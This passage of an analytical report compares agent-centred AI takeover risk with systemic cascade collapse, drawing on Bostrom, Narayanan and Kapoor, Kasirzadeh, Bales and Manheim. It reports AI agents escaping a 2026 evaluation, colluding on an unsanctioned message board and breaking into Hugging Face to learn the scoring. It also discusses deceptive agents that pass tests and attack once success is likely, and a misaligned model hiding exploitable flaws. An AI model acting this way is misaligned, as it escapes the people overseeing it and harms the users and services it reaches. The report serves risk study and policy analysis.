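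However, the damage in Bostrom's case adds up, as emissions do in the atmosphere, while in a cascade one failure causes the next. Adding slack between the parts could stop a cascade but would not reduce emissions. Bostrom looks instead to stronger global governance and, for the first type, to policing intensive enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an attack. He calculates that if continuous monitoring cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such a system because he considers them well known, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

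### What Bostrom now says about timing

In a 2025 interview with the London Standard, Bostrom said of AI progress, "It's all happening now" (quoted in Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). He does not support the halt Yudkowsky wants. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive if nothing changes.

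His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates, they could expect about 1,400. With a probability $x$ that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be about 33%. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. For many of his settings, the advice is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

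The 97% is a limit on acceptable risk, not an estimate of the actual risk. It comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years and the decision to count only people who already exist. Bostrom cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations also count and the delays lower existential risk. In his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that an overall judgement would need factors the paper leaves out. Still, the paper shows that a person can take the danger from superintelligent agents very seriously and oppose a long halt. The five premises describe a risk, but choosing a policy also requires a view about whose lives count and what is lost by waiting.

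### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal over decades while people stayed in control. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability must turn into power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment.

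Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against decisive advantage. They think AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, not with unaided people. They consider chess misleading because it rewards speed of calculation so heavily that a human partner adds almost nothing, which is true of few real tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a superintelligence would have no easy way to outmanoeuvre everyone.

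Narayanan and Kapoor also expect developers to have many chances to correct their mistakes. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This argument works well for a clumsy, literal-minded machine but less well for the agent in the calculation above, which would pass every test as long as its chance of success was below 1%. They treat such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. Testing can itself go wrong, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, though people survived that failure and could investigate it.

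They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the question. But unlike the asteroid's path, the risk from AI depends on what people build while they are studying it.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, and that control without alignment is enough. On speed, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which AI begins to improve itself. They think their case would hold even if AI methods improved much faster, because both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deploying AI.

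Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the whole economy, where firms have to reorganise before they benefit, but an AI laboratory can use its own tools at once. If automation made the laboratory's research much faster, institutions might have less time to adapt than they had with electricity. In the agent-centred argument, harm could also come before deployment, because a capable system could escape while its developers were still testing it. However, even if research became very fast, that would not show that one system could outpace all its rivals, or what goals it would have.

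On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, in which they include early warning systems, stronger cyberdefences and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, because it concentrates power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later defence of their position, calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One can accept their policy without accepting their picture of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool, but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, since defenders will need capable AI against increasingly capable attackers.

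Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that stronger defences only delay defeat by a sufficiently superior opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the two policies can conflict. Encouraging open-source AI would spread defensive tools widely and prevent a few companies from controlling them, but it would also make an uncontrollable superintelligence harder to contain, if one is possible after all.

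## Where the two accounts disagree, and the work that compares them

Centeno's collaborators include people who study existential risk. *How Worlds Collapse* has chapters by Haydn Belfield and Anders Sandberg, who both work on existential risk, and by Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The astronomer Martin Rees, of the same centre, endorsed the book. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, co-wrote the 2021 paper on farming.

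Sandberg and Kemp also co-wrote, with ten others, an article that tries to join the two fields. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) draw on Centeno's 2015 account of the global system. They observe that research on systemic risk typically deals with smaller catastrophes than research on global catastrophic risk, where their rough threshold is the death of 10% of humanity. So some of the apparent disagreement between the two groups arises because they are often discussing events of different sizes.

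Early work on global catastrophes often treated the risk from an asteroid as only the risk of an impact. Arnscheidt and colleagues add vulnerability, meaning how the global system responds when something hits it. They also warn against using "the system" to excuse anyone. In climate change, a few companies extract most of the fossil fuel, but it is also true that the global economy makes this highly profitable and billions of people want the energy. Similarly, a laboratory could build a dangerous agent because competition rewarded speed, and the explanation would then include both the agent and the system.

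### Whether catastrophe needs an AI with its own goals

The most direct comparison is *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* by Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper describes two paths to existential catastrophe. On the decisive path, a superintelligence causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative path, many AI systems do smaller kinds of harm that wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

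Harm also spreads differently on the two paths. A superintelligence could reach almost every part of the economy, and each gain in computing power would help it make the next. Ordinary AI systems disturb particular areas, such as finance or the news, and the damage compounds where those areas meet. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040, which runs roughly like this:

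1. AI assistants and connected devices have become part of almost everything people do. Personalized propaganda and faked evidence have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
2. Criminals break in through household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Democracies as well as dictatorships practise mass surveillance, and trust has worn away.
3. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the United States and China lead separate economic blocs.
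4. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and riots follow.
5. The old disinformation now sets people against one another and slows repairs. Small errors in AI systems grow and spread into health care and communications.
6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the collapse may become irreversible.

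The system becomes more fragile in steps 1 to 3 and fails in steps 4 to 6, much as the four suppliers' loads rose gradually from 70 to 90 before they failed together. None of the steps requires an AI with aims of its own.

The trigger is a weak point in the story. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a coordinated attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster in a healthy one too, so we can't tell from the story how much the earlier damage contributed. Measuring that would require applying the same shock to a healthy society and a weakened one. A simulation could do this, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations of this kind. She also sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. That is a fair reply to anyone who ignores the accumulative path, but it isn't evidence that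 the two are equally likely.

The other paper on this question, Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), comes from Oxford. It examines a polycrisis, in which several crises make one another worse. Bales first grants much of what Bostrom's critics believe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that nobody builds an insatiable agent like the paperclip maximizer. He then asks whether AI could still cause an existential catastrophe.

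Bales's answer depends on harms that weaken society's ability to deal with other harms. If AI increases unemployment and inequality, people may stop cooperating with the state. Frequent emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who can buy protection have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is happening. These problems are close to Centeno's list of what failed societies have in common. Bales also relies partly on Peter Turchin, who wrote the last chapter of Centeno's book.

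Bales sees three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. In one, a few states, companies or rulers might gain extreme and lasting power. In another, which he calls systemic control loss, people might gradually lose control. Groups that hand decisions to AI would outcompete groups that don't, so no group could withdraw alone without losing to the rest, and AI systems would eventually make most of the important decisions. Those systems would serve the narrow interests of their owners, or pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, that only partly match human wellbeing.

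Systemic control loss does not fit neatly into either account. The danger Yudkowsky describes involves a single agent trying to take over, which systemic control loss does not require. It also need not be a collapse by the Princeton group's definition, which requires the loss of a core function, because electricity and food supplies might continue.

The remaining route is an ordinary AI takeover that succeeds because society is already in trouble. If AI systems hold much power from the start, they need less skill to seize the rest, and a divided public is slower to notice or respond. In the earlier calculation, an agent attacked once its chance of success passed 1%, so an agent that would cooperate at 0.5% would attack if a polycrisis raised its chance to 2%. Someone who worries only about takeover therefore has a reason to care about inequality and weakened institutions.

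Bales presents all this as plausible enough to study but doesn't claim it is likely. He sets aside cases in which AI's benefits outweigh its harms, for instance by improving cyberdefence more than cyberattack. His paper gives good reason to study power concentration and systemic control loss alongside takeover, but we can't tell from it which deserves the most attention.

### Whether a cascade can do permanent damage

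A defender of Bostrom could accept Kasirzadeh's whole story and still ask why the survivors would not rebuild. A hostile superintelligence would have a reason to stop them, but nothing in a blackout or a market crash would deliberately do so.

The best argument that systemic failure could be inescapable starts from Bostrom's own metaphor of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* adds that civilization could be ruined even if no black ball is ever drawn, because the white (beneficial) and grey (mixed) balls could accumulate until civilization is too complicated to hold together. Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

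The simplest version of the mechanism is arithmetic. If a system needs all $N$ of its components, and component $i$ fails independently with probability $F_i$, the whole fails with probability

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i).$$

Manheim contrasts an old family farm, which depended on the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, with a modern one that also needs satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If every component had a 1% chance of failing in a year (an invented figure), a farm with three essential components would have about a 3% chance of failing that year, and one with a hundred would have about a 63% chance. Real farms fail much less often than this because they can find substitutes, so the argument depends on substitutes disappearing.

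Manheim gives some evidence that they do. Carmakers had tried to spread their supply risks, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory. In research he cites on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing, 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back.

For a collapse, Manheim needs three conditions:

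- People cannot replace the complex systems with simpler ones.
- Failures are rare enough for complexity to grow past the point where anyone could repair or replace what breaks.
- Failures set one another off, or many systems rely on the same weak point.

The middle condition implies that a moderate investment in safety could make matters worse by preventing the small failures that would have warned people while the system was still simple enough to fix.

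Manheim says he would be wrong if future technology favoured robustness in every critical field, if resources became so abundant that spare capacity cost almost nothing, or if engineers got good at finding hidden weaknesses in advance. The last looks more likely than it once did because AI now finds many software flaws, although attackers can use the same ability. He also accepts that computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to survive expected failures.

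His case for permanence rests on the first condition. Factories scrap old production lines, and skills vanish when older workers leave, so a society can't simply go back to its earlier technology. Centeno made a similar point about the internet and the technology of 1975. But a society that can't return to an earlier way of life may still build a new one, perhaps over centuries. So the hysteresis that the Princeton group requires of a collapse is a weaker condition than the permanent loss that makes a catastrophe existential.

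Belfield leans more toward recovery. In a short summary of his chapter, he writes that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, though nobody can rule out either. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's. That concern fits well with Centeno's sociology, because a society could rebuild its power stations but lose for a very long time the institutions that had made its government legitimate.

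Historical cases support both sides. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, but it could draw on people and supplies from elsewhere, which might not be possible after a global collapse. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations fell without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected than they were. Her example, Covid, shows how fast trouble can spread but is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. The city of Rome did not pass its ancient peak population until the twentieth century, so an observer in the year 1000 could easily have mistaken its slow recovery for no recovery.

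Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, turn this into a general rule. Severe disruption does not by itself establish human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and neither does a failure to recover by some chosen date. Each needs its own explanation of why people could not survive, adapt or rebuild. Their accounting makes it easier to see where Centeno and Bostrom part:

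$$P(E)=P(C)\,(1-Q)+P(E\text{ without }C).$$

Here $C$ is a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, $E$ is any of those three permanent outcomes, and $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all three if $C$ happens. The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so these are invented. If a great cascade has a 10% chance of happening and humanity would avoid permanent loss in 95% of cases, it contributes 0.5% to existential risk. If a hostile superintelligence has only a 1% chance of arising but would make permanent loss certain, it contributes 1%, twice as much, though it is ten times less likely. If the cascade's $Q$, the chance of avoiding permanent loss, is 80% instead of 95%, the cascade contributes 2% and becomes the larger risk.

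Centeno's theory is mainly about how a catastrophe of the first kind begins and spreads. It deals much less with $Q$, although the ranking of the two dangers depends heavily on it. Historical collapses are weak evidence because none was global, and there has been no superintelligence to observe. People who care mostly about the lives lost in a catastrophe can leave $Q$ aside, and for them the more likely disaster may well take priority.

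### Whether to govern the connections or the building of superintelligence

Governments should look at reserves, substitutes and shared dependence if the danger comes from connections between systems, but should control who builds AI agents, or forbid building them, if it comes from the agents themselves. Kasirzadeh wants both approaches. For decisive risks, she proposes central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Her proposal resembles the polycentric governance that Centeno and his co-authors favoured, but adds a central authority.

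Manheim contrasts his remedies with Bostrom's more sharply. Both see a use for restricting some technology and for effective global governance. But Bostrom also suggests preventive policing, which targets people with dangerous motives, and fragility does not depend on anyone having such motives. Manheim would instead direct research money towards technologies that increase resilience. He regards resilience as a public good because a firm that fails can lose no more than everything it has, however much its failure harms others.

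The main proposals do quite different work against the two dangers:

| Measure | Against a cascade | Against a hostile superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves and spare capacity | Absorb shocks up to a certain size | May lower its chance of success, but it can plan around them |
| Varied suppliers and software | Keep one fault from reaching everyone | Force it to find several weaknesses instead of one |
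| Alignment of AI with human goals | Leaves outages and shared faults in place | Removes the motive to attack |
| A halt to building superintelligence | Leaves present dependence in place | Prevents the danger for as long as the halt holds |

Reserves protect less well against an adversary because engineers usually size them for accidents. The five suppliers, for example, carry 72 units each, with a limit of 100, and can survive the loss of one. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, two or more fail together on about one day in a thousand. An attacker who can disable two suppliers can do so on any day, and the remaining three then fail because they face 120 units each. More slack would raise the number of suppliers the attacker had to hit, but an opponent that learns can also look for whatever the reserves have in common, such as the software that switches them on.

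Alignment has a similar limit, because AI can do what each user wants and still cause wider harm. The farm software in the earlier example recommended the best crop for each farmer and left the region short of food in a drought. Two AI systems could each do what its owner wants and together set off a market crash. Solving alignment would therefore remove the danger that most worries Yudkowsky, but much of the risk that concerns Centeno would remain.

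The remedies support each other when AI has to be switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an off switch may not be enough when essential services depend on the system, or when others have already acted on its outputs. A hospital that can run for a week without its AI can afford to disconnect it on suspicion alone. Without that reserve, its managers might wait for proof, which could come too late if the system is deceptive. Manual fallbacks are therefore worth paying for under either account, and they would make a treaty to halt AI easier to obey.

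The two accounts conflict over how concentrated AI development should be. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence would prefer a few large, closely watched developers, or none. But if a handful of companies supply the models for every bank, farm and hospital, one fault can reach all of them. Having more developers to choose from would reduce that shared dependence but make inspection harder. Bales adds a political concern, giving particular priority to preventing concentrated power. The conflict is less severe if the restrictions apply only to the most capable systems and many firms can supply the less capable ones that run infrastructure. It is uncertain whether that division would last, because today's most capable system may be an ordinary commercial product in two years.

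### Two events of 2026

The following comparison is this report's own and uses two events that fell far short of catastrophe. In one, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that many of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

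The break-in supports part of the agent-centred argument, because the agents crossed a boundary meant to contain them and pursued an unwanted means to an end without being asked. It does not support the claim about a decisive advantage, since people discovered the break-in and could study it afterwards. Centeno's approach draws attention to the message board, an unintended connection that let agents designed to work alone act together. An inspector who tested one agent at a time might have missed this connection. However, the break-in would have counted as a cascade only if it had caused further failures among the people who rely on the platform.

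The other event concerns the cryptography that protects the internet. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of that cryptography while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, said the public faced no immediate threat, and told the US government first. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected.

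Centeno's account fits better here. A bank and a hospital can both follow the rules exactly and still be exposed on the same day, because the flaw is in something they share. Sienicki and Sienicki would class an attack on such a flaw as a common-mode failure, in which one weakness directly disables many services. It would become a cascade only if those services then brought down others. Manheim's point about old systems also applies, because replacements exist but everyone who depends on the old methods has to switch.

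On the agent-centred argument, the discovery is still alarming because a misaligned system with the same ability might keep such a weakness to itself and use it against many targets at once. The people directing these models could choose to warn the government. The reserves that protect against accidents would be little help against such an attack. Two companies made their discoveries separately, so restraint by either one would not have been enough. A halt might prevent more capable models from finding the next flaw, but the present flaw would remain until people replaced the flawed technology, which is worth doing quickly whichever account is right.
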